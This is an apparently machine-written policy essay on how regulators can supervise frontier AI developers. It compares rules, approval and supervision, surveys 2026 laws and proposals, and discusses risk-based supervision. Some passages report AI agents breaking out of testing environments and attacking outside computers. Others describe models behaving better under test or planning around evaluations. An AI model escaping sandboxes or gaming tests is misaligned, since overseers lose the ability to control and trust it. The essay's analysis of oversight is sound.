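# Supervising frontier AI developers: how a regulator can be quick, careful, responsive and independent

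## Why regulators are asked to be quick, careful, responsive and independent at once

A regulator is a public body that places duties on firms or people to protect others from harm. Medicines, banks, aircraft and factory emissions have had regulators for decades. Some governments are beginning to regulate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. These companies are few, know far more about their models than outside officials do, and release new models every few weeks or months.

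Officials who oversee frontier AI developers face a difficulty much older than AI. Malcolm Sparrow's *The Regulatory Craft* (2000) starts from a list of contradictory demands on regulators, who are told to process things faster but take more care, and to respond better to the firms they regulate without being captured by them. Capture means steering a regulator's decisions away from the public interest and towards the firms' interests. Sparrow, who teaches regulators at Harvard's Kennedy School, wrote the book for regulatory and law-enforcement officials of every kind, but the list closely fits the oversight of AI developers.

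Each demand is reasonable on its own, but part of the trouble is that the same public presses different ones at different times. Sparrow (2020), in *Fundamentals of Regulatory Design*, describes this pattern for rare catastrophes. People ask why the government was asleep after a disaster, then complain that regulation is suffocating the economy after a long quiet spell. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which polices companies and financial markets, has faced both complaints. According to an article from ANZSOG, the Australia and New Zealand School of Government, critics used to call ASIC intrusive because it used its enforcement powers more than some of its peers did, and the pressure to cut red tape lasted until the Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in banking and finance. The inquiry then faulted ASIC for being too lenient with the banks.

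Governments also add demands on regulators without removing any. The British government has asked its regulators for ways to encourage growth, including by "responsible risk taking". Civil Service World's *In defence of regulators* replies that most of them already have a growth objective, often among many others, and balance these objectives every day. Officials who are asked again to favour growth still have to work out which check to drop.

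### Policy and practice

Sparrow distinguishes regulatory policy from regulatory practice, which discussions of "regulatory reform" tend to conflate. Policy is what the rules say, and practice is what officials do once the rules exist, such as deciding whom to inspect, what data to collect, how far to trust a firm's account of itself, and when to use the law or try something else. Academic lawyers and economists mostly study policy, and Sparrow apologises to practitioners for how little practical instruction anyone offers them.

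Two regulators with the same policy, set out in identical statutes, can differ completely in practice. If the statute obliges developers to report serious safety incidents, an engineer at one regulator might read a report the same afternoon, while a clerk at the other files it for the annual review. A legislature can therefore write a good law and still get a regulator that is slow, careless or captured.

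Writing on frontier AI often focuses on policy rather than on how officials carry it out. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), for example, discusses how specific the requirements on developers should be in legislation, regulation and voluntary standards. How officials carry out policy matters most under supervision, where they can obtain non-public information and have discretion over how to act on it. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills recommends supervision for AI and traces it to the oversight of banks. Because officials have so much discretion, the quality of the result depends largely on them, and Wills accepts that it depends on whom the government hires as well as on how it designs the institution.

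### What each demand means

Arguments about whether a regulator is too slow or too soft go nowhere unless the words refer to something that an outsider could check.

| Demand | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Quick | The time from a firm's notice to the regulator's decision, in the slowest cases as well as the typical one |
| Careful | The number of serious defects that the review missed and that came to light later |
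| Responsive | Whether the firm gets answers it can use, and whether it can predict how officials will apply the rules |
| Independent | Whether decisions stay the same when the firm's interests change and the evidence does not |

Speed is much the easiest of these qualities to measure, so it gets too much weight when regulators are judged. In a policy brief on the faultlines of regulation, MDRAN (2025) criticizes measures of regulators' effectiveness for often focusing on outputs, such as decisions per month, instead of outcomes. Outcomes such as safety are harder to measure, because a missed defect may take a year to surface and a year without an accident may be luck.

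Responsiveness is easy to confuse with keeping firms happy. The predictability half of it has a good definition in *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation*, which describes certainty as the ability to know in advance how agencies will apply and enforce a rule. On that test a firm that correctly foresees a refusal has a responsive regulator, however little it likes the answer. (The theory known as responsive regulation is a separate matter: it holds that a regulator should begin with persuasion and escalate when persuasion fails.)

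A single decision cannot show whether a regulator is independent, because a regulator that agrees with a firm may have found that the firm is right. Evidence of undue influence would come from a pattern, such as milder decisions whenever a firm has more money at stake. A regulator could also test its independence directly by giving a second team the same file without the firm's name and comparing the two decisions.

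### The six conflicts

The four demands form six pairs. Some pairs conflict inherently, and others conflict only because the regulator lacks staff, information or sensible procedures. Money and management can fix those shortages, but someone has to choose between the demands when the conflict is inherent.

Speed and care partly conflict by nature. Some tests cannot be hurried, and some defects show only after weeks of use, so a decision on day five rests on less evidence than a decision on day fifty. But a file can also spend much of its time with a regulator in a queue, where nobody is examining it. In an invented example, four developers each release a model every two months, which makes 24 releases a year, and a proper review takes six weeks. The average number of reviews in progress is the number of releases per week multiplied by the length of a review in weeks, which is 24/52 × 6, or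 about 2.8. A regulator with staff for three reviews at a time can just keep up, but one with staff for two completes about 17 a year and falls behind by nearly seven, so developers wait longer and longer without any model getting a closer look. Heavy procedure also adds delay without closer scrutiny. One leader at a regulator, in an interview for *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* (2025), admitted that staff can delay things, lose proportion and "build a whole bureaucracy".

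Being quick and being responsive usually go together, because firms like fast answers. They conflict when every firm wants a tailored answer, because the procedure for giving each one slows the regulator down. In the early 2000s, American investment funds needed an individual order from the Securities and Exchange Commission exempting them from the general rules for many new products. An industry lawyer in Financial Planning's *Efficiency Tops SEC's Agenda Regulators Want to Expedite Applications* asked how funds could innovate when the process took so long. One proposed remedy was to turn the exemptions that officials granted repeatedly into ordinary rules, which would free staff to handle unusual requests.

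Speed and independence conflict when a regulator in a hurry relies on the developer for information. An official with five days to judge a model will read the developer's own test report, because running separate tests would take longer. The regulator's view then starts from the firm's, even if both act in good faith. This conflict is not inherent, since it shrinks if the regulator already has access and has prepared its own tests before the request arrives.

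It is harder for a regulator to be both careful and responsive. Firms want stable rules, but a careful regulator changes its requirements when it learns of a new danger. Some unpredictability is therefore unavoidable under any procedure. Wills concedes that the flexibility that lets supervisors adapt can leave firms unsure how to comply. But some of what firms complain about is avoidable. Food companies interviewed for *In the interest of food safety*, a study of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, objected to constantly changing rules, but also to inconsistency between regulators and to officials who knew too little about the industry. The regulators believed they understood the companies' difficulties, but the companies disagreed. Better information and coordination would address the inconsistency and lack of knowledge without making regulators less careful.

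A shortage of qualified staff brings care and independence into conflict, although in principle they support each other. The people most likely to spot a subtle defect in a frontier model have often worked for a developer or could easily get a job with one, and an examiner who hopes to join the firm has a reason to go easy on it. Wills treats excessive deference as a weak form of capture and thinks the risk is greatest where firms can pay far more than the public sector.

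The deepest conflict is between being responsive and being independent. Laurence Tai argues in *Harnessing Industry Influence* that shielding a regulator from industry, the usual advice for preventing capture, also deprives it of information. Firms pay to produce information for the regulator because they value the chance to influence it. A regulator that shuts out this influence loses the information and gives firms less reason to produce any. Tai's argument seems right as far as it goes, but firms select information that helps them persuade, so its value to the public depends on whether officials can check it. Contact with industry also affects the officials themselves. A focus-group participant in *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* said that the regulator could obsess over its reputation, especially with industry.

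A regulator can't resolve these conflicting demands by finding an answer that suits everyone. Sparrow argues that if such an answer existed, market forces and shrewd negotiation would have produced it, and regulation would not have been needed. For the same reason, he had earlier rejected customer service as a general model for regulators, who impose obligations as well as provide services. If an agency orders a firm to change its product but treats it as a customer, the agency gives up some of its independence.

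### What frontier AI changes

These tensions also arise in other industries. Wills notes that governments already supervise aviation, nuclear power and drugs, where firms also know more than officials. Frontier AI makes it harder for a regulator to be both quick and careful and, at the same time, harder to be both responsive and independent.

Only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at any one time, as *From Principles to Rules* observes, so a regulator can get to know each of them well. But an official who falls out with one developer may lose the cooperation of a large part of the industry, and there are too few firms to check for bias by comparing hundreds of similar decisions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have had a clear target because capability rose predictably with the computing power used for pretraining, the stage in which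 a model learns from a very large body of data. If progress comes to depend on other methods, more companies may compete at the frontier than do now, with less predictable results. A government could try to preserve or create a bottleneck that keeps the field easy to watch, but the paper warns that this could concentrate the industry artificially and give firms significant opportunities to capture the regulator.

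Even the definition of a frontier developer depends on facts that developers hold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely. The definition includes "could" because many of the paper's proposed precautions have to begin before anyone knows what a model can do. The paper suggests a threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training, as a first way to identify such models, but acknowledges that its definition is too imprecise for regulatory use. Statutes now define the developer by training compute, revenue or both. Officials can use a threshold to decide which developers to examine, but it reveals very little about a model's dangerous capabilities, which can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed even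 by the developer. Officials therefore depend on a firm's cooperation for evidence that the firm may have only in part.

When developers release models often, both slow and hasty reviews do harm. A release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, whether a few partners or the public. If a review takes longer than the gap between models, the regulator finishes judging a model that the developer has already replaced. Meanwhile the developer loses sales, and perhaps its position against a rival whose model passed review a month earlier. Users go without the better model, including any fixes for faults in the old one.

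Acting too hastily can cause harm that a regulator cannot reverse. Anderljung and colleagues stress how difficult it is to prevent misuse of a deployed model or to stop its capabilities from spreading. Once a developer has posted a model for anyone to download, a regulator cannot recall every copy. By contrast, it can end a mistaken delay, although it cannot restore the lost time. This is a reason to accept some delay where the possible harm is severe and permanent, but it does little to justify delaying everything. Anderljung and colleagues also warn against both overregulation and moving too slowly for the pace of AI progress.

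A new model, unlike a new drug in its maker's warehouse, may do harm before it is released. It may already be in internal deployment, meaning that the developer is using it for its own work, before a release or without one. The model may be writing the company's software while outsiders do not know that it exists. Evasion of human control, one of the dangerous capabilities that Anderljung and colleagues list, does not depend on a release. Wills wants supervisors to be able to learn of capability gains that developers have not announced and to monitor how developers use their own AI tools. Internal deployment complicates even speed, the simplest of the four demands, because a regulator normally measures its speed from the day a firm asks for a decision, and a developer that only wants to use its model in-house may have nothing to ask for.

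## Choosing a form of oversight and the powers it needs

A law on frontier AI must specify when officials may step in and on what grounds. Legislators can choose from four main forms of oversight: detailed rules, broad principles, approval before release, and supervision. Most working regimes mix them, but each form makes it easier for a regulator to meet some of the demands for speed, care, responsiveness and independence, and harder to meet others.

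### Detailed rules and broad principles

A law can set principles, which state what a firm must achieve, or rules, which state what it must do. *From Principles to Rules*, by Jonas Schuett and his co-authors, gives an example of each. The principle is that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and the rule is that developers must test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol.

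An official can apply a rule quickly, because they only have to check whether the developer followed the protocol. Rules also support independence, since an official with little discretion has few favours to give, and they let developers know in advance what will pass. They do much less to make supervision careful. Schuett and his co-authors warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Suppose a protocol dates from when models mostly answered questions, and a developer has since built a system in which hundreds of copies of a model work together. The developer can pass every test without anyone checking what the copies do as a group. Officials would have to write a new protocol, and they would probably need developers' help, so the firms could still influence the outcome through the drafting.

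Under a broad principle, a developer can't defend itself by showing that it followed an outdated checklist, and officials can act on a danger that nobody foresaw when the law passed. But officials have to make a judgement in every case, which takes longer and costs more, and developers can't be sure what will satisfy the regulator. A regulator with few experts of its own will also be less independent, because its staff will tend to adopt the developer's view of what "secure" means.

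Schuett and his co-authors recommend that legislators first require developers to follow high-level principles, and add rules only where they can already write good ones. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers complied, and governments would urgently build up the regulators' expertise. Requirements would probably become more specific over time, moving from principles towards rules.

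*From Principles to Rules* lists the assumptions this sequence depends on. Risks are poorly understood and change fast, and many safety practices are still new. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators have limited expertise and access, yet they can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Finally, developers can cope with some uncertainty about what the law requires. Schuett and his co-authors accept that a reader who rejects these assumptions may prefer more rules from the start.

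The assumption about what regulators do well seems the least secure. An official who can't write a good security test may also struggle to recognise one. Comparing several developers' tests makes this easier, but the official needs access to all of them. Principles therefore need close oversight to have much effect. A government that passed them but delayed hiring staff would have little more than a promise from each developer. Some requirements could become rules immediately. For example, a legislature can set a deadline for reporting incidents without waiting for the science of AI safety to mature.

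### Approval before release

The best-known model for approval is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a new drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test a product before taking a further step, such as releasing it, and uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. A drug company tests a molecule on animals and then on people in a series of trials. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, which then submits a very large file of evidence and waits for a decision.

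Much of the case for approval is that the veto changes a firm's behaviour long before the decision. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator usually sets a higher standard than the firm would set for itself, so the firm tests more. A drug company also earns more from its newest products than from older ones, and it will soon need approval for the next one, so it has a reason to behave well in front of the regulator. Frontier developers, who compete on their newest models, would have a similar reason. If the evidence is unclear, approval makes the developer wait, whereas under most other forms of oversight the release goes ahead unless officials find the fault in time. This difference matters most when a release is irreversible. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed drug-style approval for AI in November 2026.

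The case against requiring approval is that frontier AI lacks several of the conditions that make approval workable for drugs. A molecule stays the same after the regulator approves it, but a developer or customer can fine-tune a model (train it further) or build it into software that lets it carry out longer and more complicated tasks, and either change can alter the risk. The regulator could never keep up if every change needed fresh approval, but if none did, people would soon be using systems that differed from the ones it had approved.

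Drug regulators also know fairly well what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from medicines for decades and can estimate how likely it is. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI. Testers use red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that these tests mostly cover scenarios people have already imagined. Similarly, bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model could also behave better during a test than in use, a problem that drug regulators do not have with molecules.

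A regulator can easily tell that a drug trial is taking place, because the company has to register the drug and many doctors and hospitals take part. An AI developer, however, can test a model in its own offices and keep the results to itself. An unsuccessful drug on a company's shelf is also unlikely to hurt anyone, but a thief could steal an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should start earlier, with a large training run or even with the operation of the data centre.

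They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI. Large training runs need so much computing power that the companies supplying it may be able to detect them, and testing methods may improve. But their evidence from drug regulation shows why a regulator that adopts approval soon can't assume that later checks will make up for a thin review. Companies had promised 85 further studies of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled only 26 of those commitments. A firm has less reason to hurry with safety work once it has permission to sell.

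Requiring approval before release gives officials their best chance to be careful, because they review everything before it reaches the public. That review also makes approval the slowest form of oversight. Approval concentrates pressure on a single decision worth a great deal of money to the firm, which makes the regulator's independence harder to protect than under a rule that applies to every firm.

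Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed an agency modelled on aviation regulation, which combines approval with supervision. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft design before airlines may fly it, continues to oversee the manufacturer and the airlines, and can ground the aircraft if a fault appears. Continuing oversight would help with AI models that change after release. But certification works best for a design that stays fixed for years, so an AI agency would have to put much more of its effort into oversight after approval.

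### Supervision and Wills's three conditions

Supervisors can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and interview employees at every level without waiting for an application or a suspected violation. They can respond with anything from informal advice to a delayed launch. Wills would have the law prohibit developers from training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky systems. They would notify the government before a frontier training run, describe their security, and share the results of safety tests. The proposal assumes that a few companies each do such a run only once or twice a year. At the present pace of releases, a regulator that staffed itself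 on that assumption could soon have too few people.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only where it is necessary. He considers it necessary when no other form of regulation can achieve the objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion. He concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

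**No other form of oversight is adequate.** Wills argues that AI changes too fast for rigid rules, and that lawsuits after the event are a poor remedy for harm to a whole society, such as harm from AI that helps people develop weapons. Many of the worst risks are also still speculative, so a government needs a way to monitor them without restricting the technology too early. Supervision lets officials gather information first and hold back stricter measures until they have evidence.

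This condition is easiest to meet for internal deployment, which a review of releases would miss. A disclosure rule can address part of the problem, and California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But an official who reads something odd in a summary needs to be able to question the engineer who ran the test, which a disclosure rule does not allow. The condition is harder to meet for familiar problems such as physical security, where ordinary rules and inspections might be enough. A legislature that took Wills's test seriously would apply it to each objective separately and could end up with supervision for only some of them.

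**The objective outweighs the danger of discretion.** Wills himself lists several dangers besides excessive deference and uncertainty for firms. Supervisors may make arbitrary or biased decisions, which conflict with the principle that the law should treat everyone alike. They may also use their powers so vigorously that they block useful products. The scope of supervision may grow until officials overlook the most serious risks. And a regulator that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers.

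The drawbacks of supervision have to be weighed against the harm it might prevent. California's law counts an event as catastrophic if it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. People disagree widely about how likely such events are, but the evidence from 2026 is better than what Wills had in 2025. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' computers. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they make it harder to dismiss loss of control as speculation.

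The balance also depends on which power an official uses. Misjudging a document wastes some of the developer's time, but wrongly delaying a launch can let a rival take the market. With so few developers, one biased decision could reshape the industry. It therefore makes sense to give supervisors broad access early and to attach more conditions to orders, such as written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. Wills's plan moves in this direction. Supervisors would begin by spreading good safety practices among developers, and would delay releases, demand changes or revoke licences only if they found serious risks.

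Wills argues that supervision could succeed, based on its record in other industries such as aviation and nuclear power. He thinks regulators can attract talented people despite lower pay by offering them a public purpose and real authority.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) is less confident. It predicts that a supervisor will depend on the laboratory both for access and for the expertise to understand what it sees. It also argues that every older form of oversight fails in some respect when applied to frontier AI. Bank supervision, the model for Wills's proposal, fails at national borders. An AI system may also be able to understand a test and plan around it, which a bank's loans cannot do.

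Banking also shows how much staff and reporting supervision can require. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and banks report hundreds or thousands of measures of their business every quarter. An AI regulator would need far fewer people, because it would supervise only a handful of developers. But it could not copy the banks' reporting forms, since nobody has agreed on equivalent measures of a model's safety.

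This condition has the least evidence of Wills's three. Supervision has succeeded elsewhere, which shows that officials can learn to oversee firms that know more than they do, but those officials had decades to learn and oversaw products that changed more slowly. A government can test the condition cheaply by hiring a small team, giving it legal access to two or three developers, and seeing whether it finds problems that the developers had missed or kept quiet about.

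If it works, supervision reconciles speed with care better than other forms of oversight, because officials already know the developer and its models when a release approaches. They can also give the developer useful answers early. Supervision's weak point is independence, because supervisors spend their days with the people they oversee and have wide discretion to go easy on them.

### Regulating the company or the model

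Whichever form of oversight a legislature chooses, it has to decide who the law covers. Most early proposals based this on a property of the model, usually the computing power used to train it. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a later amendment added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the law should target the company rather than the model. Shortly after SB 1047 was vetoed, OpenAI released o1, which improved on earlier models largely by using more computing power on each answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding and was the kind of model that worried people about cyberattacks, but it almost certainly used too little training compute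 to meet SB 1047's threshold.

Compute is also difficult to count. Developers often restart a training run from an earlier point after a failure, and they use existing models to generate training data. The law would have to specify whether to count the lost work and the compute used to generate the data. States could answer these questions differently, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a trigger based directly on dangerous properties, such as a strong tendency to deceive, but this would reward developers for not looking for those properties.

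They also reject a law regulating the uses of AI as the main answer to frontier risks. Users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training, and may be its victims. Such a law can also burden far more people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required businesses to write impact assessments for AI systems that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it could plausibly have covered a small business that posted a job ad on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the ad.

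The sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. This threshold exempts small companies, and officials can check a budget more easily than a training run. The list of big spenders also changes more slowly than the list of leading models. Once the law covers a company, the company's duties can extend to everything it does, including dangers that a law about models would miss because they don't come from any particular model. For example, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a spy might steal a research secret that lets a foreign government build its own powerful model.

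The main objection is that spending measures a company's size but is a poor guide to danger. A developer could copy a rival's methods, reach similar capabilities for much less than $1 billion, and be exempt from the law when it most needed attention. A company might also spread its spending across affiliates, although Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for rules that cover groups of closely related companies. Officials would also have trouble proving what a company "plans" to spend. A reasonable compromise would be to use spending as the ordinary trigger and let the regulator add a smaller developer on evidence of dangerous capabilities. That power needs a clear test and a right of appeal, or officials could use it against any small firm they disliked.

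Regulators also need a reliable list of developers and the models they are building. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that people who write about AI law focus on what the rules should be and pay too little attention to the institutions that make and apply them. One of her examples is a register of frontier models. Without one, a regulator may first hear of a developer from the news, though a register does not by itself make any model safer.

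### The powers that officials had in December 2026

Governments had so far given officials much less than Wills recommends.

| Regime | Who is covered | What officials may see | Can they stop a release? | Penalties | Deadline for incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Documents, and the model itself for evaluation | No approval step, but the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and can fine it for refusing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice |
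| US federal government | Nobody under a dedicated frontier AI statute | Mainly what developers agree to share | No standing power under a dedicated statute | Only those in general law, such as consumer protection | None in a dedicated statute |
| California (SB 53) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks, incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | No | Up to $1 million per violation | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
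| New York (RAISE Act, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, above $500 million in revenue | Safety frameworks and incident reports | No approval step | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | 72 hours |
| Illinois | Large developers | Similar to California | Similar to California | — | — |
| UK | Nobody under a dedicated frontier AI statute | What developers share with the AI Security Institute | No | None | None |

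The Illinois row is based on CalMatters, which describes the Illinois and New York laws as similar to California's. A dash marks a detail that this comparison does not specify.

The EU comes closest to supervision. Its officials can demand documents, evaluate a model themselves and press a provider to withdraw it. They act after a model reaches the market, so their powers are poorly suited to models that developers use only in-house. How much these powers achieve will depend on how officials use them, as Sparrow would expect, and above all on whether the AI Office has staff who can evaluate a model before its developer replaces it.

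The American state laws rely on transparency. Developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek a penalty if they don't. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General enforces the penalty (California Governor's Office, 2025). The agency that receives a warning is therefore not the one with the power to act on it, and neither can delay a release. California's law also requires the state's technology department to recommend updates every year. This is a sensible precaution against the rules becoming outdated, but the legislature still has to make each change.

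Reporting deadlines make a large practical difference. If a developer releases a model every month, a report filed after 15 days arrives when the model is halfway to being replaced. New York's 72-hour deadline would give officials time to warn others. But a short deadline only helps if the incident has to be reported. According to CalMatters, California requires reports only for incidents that involve deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". Some of the attacks by AI agents in 2026 may therefore not have been reportable.

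Penalties of $1 million are also small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A developer that expected to earn much more from an early release might accept the fine. Fines set as a percentage of turnover, as in the EU, are harder to ignore.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

Newsom responded to the attacks on 18 September by signing an executive order that directed state agencies to recommend changes to the law. The Government Operations Agency prepared a report with the Office of Emergency Services and a panel of four outside experts, including Hadfield. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it two days later, according to Random Lengths News.

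The recommendations would move California from transparency towards supervision. The state would set minimum safety and security standards that developers would have to meet throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed private verifiers would do most of the checking. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other proposals: developers would report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, they would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could limit the use of AI to design new AI. The last two concern work inside the company, about which the state now gets little more than the developers' own summaries.

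UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal to let officials shut down a model in an emergency. They would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people would lose control of the system. Their order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

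These limits are a good answer to Wills's worry about discretion. An official who used the power to punish a critic or help a favoured company would have to defend the decision in front of a judge. But they also make the power useless for lesser problems. If a verifier found a worrying fault but no imminent catastrophe, officials would need a milder order, such as a short delay or a limit on who could use the model. The shutdown power also depends on early information. By the time the danger is obvious enough to be compelling, an agent may already have copied itself or finished its attack, so the reporting duties and the access to models probably matter more than the shutdown order.

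The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly with them on incident reports and the shutdown power. Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, after fierce opposition from several of the largest developers, is a reason for some caution about the outcome. That bill also contained outside audits and a shutdown requirement. Anthropic has welcomed the report's contribution on independent evaluation, but it could still oppose a bill that proposes a strict version.

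### The federal task force and Congress

On 4 October President Donald Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due by 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, says that the group will review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents and recommend better responses under existing powers. Officials said that the group would leave industry mainly responsible for managing the risks. The government could extend the group's work or transfer it to an agency.

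The group's review is limited to existing powers, so it is unlikely to recommend a new supervisor. It can improve coordination between agencies, but it can't give any of them a right to enter a developer's offices. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies. Consulting this widely gives the group some protection against hearing only industry's views, if the others it consults have enough technical help to challenge what the developers tell it.

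Clayton, who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, opposes a pause in development and argues that consumer-protection and product-liability law can already deal with harms from AI. Like Amodei, he compares AI with aviation, but he draws a gentler lesson. In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he recalls that the government promoted aviation and safety at the same time. Congress, however, removed the promotion of aviation from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate in 1996, after a fatal crash raised doubts that one agency could do both jobs. An AI regulator with orders to keep America in the lead would face the same conflict whenever fixing a safety problem might delay a release.

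Policy Gradients, a newsletter of the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the FRONTIER Act, a more ambitious proposal that was before Congress. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Department of Commerce about critical safety incidents. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Because this power covers development, it would apply even to unreleased models. If the Secretary had to rely on the developer's reports to learn of the danger, the power would have the same weakness as California's shutdown power.

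The bill grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Critics objected that the draft would let federal law override state rules on certain issues. The same question will arise with any new bill. A weak federal law that displaced California's could leave officials with fewer powers than they have now, while a strong one would spare developers from having to comply with several states' rules.

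Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in the November midterm elections and has promised to introduce AI safety legislation once he takes office. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

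## Deciding which risks to work on first

A supervisor with broad access to a developer could ask about hundreds of things, from the locks on the data centre to the behaviour of a model that has run for a week without human help. No agency has enough staff to pursue them all. Regulators usually respond with risk-based supervision, which directs effort according to the size and likelihood of harms. By 2010, when the regulation scholars Black and Baldwin published *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, every British regulator had a legal duty to work this way, and many regulators abroad had adopted versions of it.

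### Five meanings of "risk-based"

Officials who agree to be "risk-based" may mean very different things by it. Sparrow distinguishes several practices called risk-based, and some suit frontier AI much better than others.

For some people, being risk-based just means focusing on the most serious risks. Sparrow reports the objections that regulators may always have done this and that such a broad principle leaves the operational details open. Focusing on the most serious risks is still the right aim for AI, where harms range from giving a wrong train time to helping with a weapon, but officials need a way to tell which risks are serious.

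Many regulators take "risk-based supervision" to mean scoring firms and inspecting those with the highest scores. This makes sense for an agency that has ten thousand restaurants to inspect and enough staff to visit only a tenth of them. A frontier AI regulator supervises a handful of developers and will visit all of them, so ranking them would do little more than set the order of visits.

A regulator can also have its inspectors investigate a particular problem they identified in advance, instead of following the standard checklist. This is probably the most useful version for frontier AI, because the dangers change from month to month.

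People in industry often hope that a risk-based regulator will tolerate more small breaches. Some tolerance is sensible, since an official who chases a late form has less time for a dangerous model. But tolerance also invites capture, because each breach an official lets pass is a small favour that usually nobody records. Minor breaches can also be early signs of major ones, as when an AI agent contacts an outside computer and happens to do no damage. A regulator could reduce both dangers by writing down in advance which breaches it will let pass, logging each one, and looking again when the same breach occurs at several developers.

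Finally, regulators may delegate to firms more of the work of finding and controlling risks. Sparrow notes that some regulators, especially in Europe, came to associate risk-based practice with trusting, light-touch self-regulation. An AI regulator has to delegate some of this work, because only the developer can watch its models all day. But of the five practices, this one is the most likely to lead to capture, because officials who rely on a firm's controls gradually adopt its view of what is safe.

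Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), which regulated banks and other financial firms until 2013, told firms to show that they were treating customers fairly. Black and Baldwin describe how the firms responded with customer satisfaction surveys. The FSA objected that customers often can't tell whether an investment suits them, so a satisfied customer may have bought the wrong product. The firms cared about whether customers would come back, and couldn't see the difference between satisfying them and treating them fairly. An AI developer might similarly report how often its model refuses harmful requests, when the regulator needs to know what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

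### Scoring by probability and impact

Most scoring systems start by calculating risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its impact. Officials usually estimate the danger inherent in a firm's business, then adjust the score for the quality of its management and controls.

| Harm | Chance in a year | Damage if it happens | Score: expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of users' private conversations | 20% | $50 million | $10 million |
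| A long failure of a model that hospitals use | 2% | $400 million | $8 million |
| A disastrous cyberattack with a stolen model | 0.01% | $100 billion | $10 million |

The formula works reasonably well for the leak. If each developer really has a leak about once every five years, a regulator watching five developers will see one a year on average and can soon correct a bad estimate.

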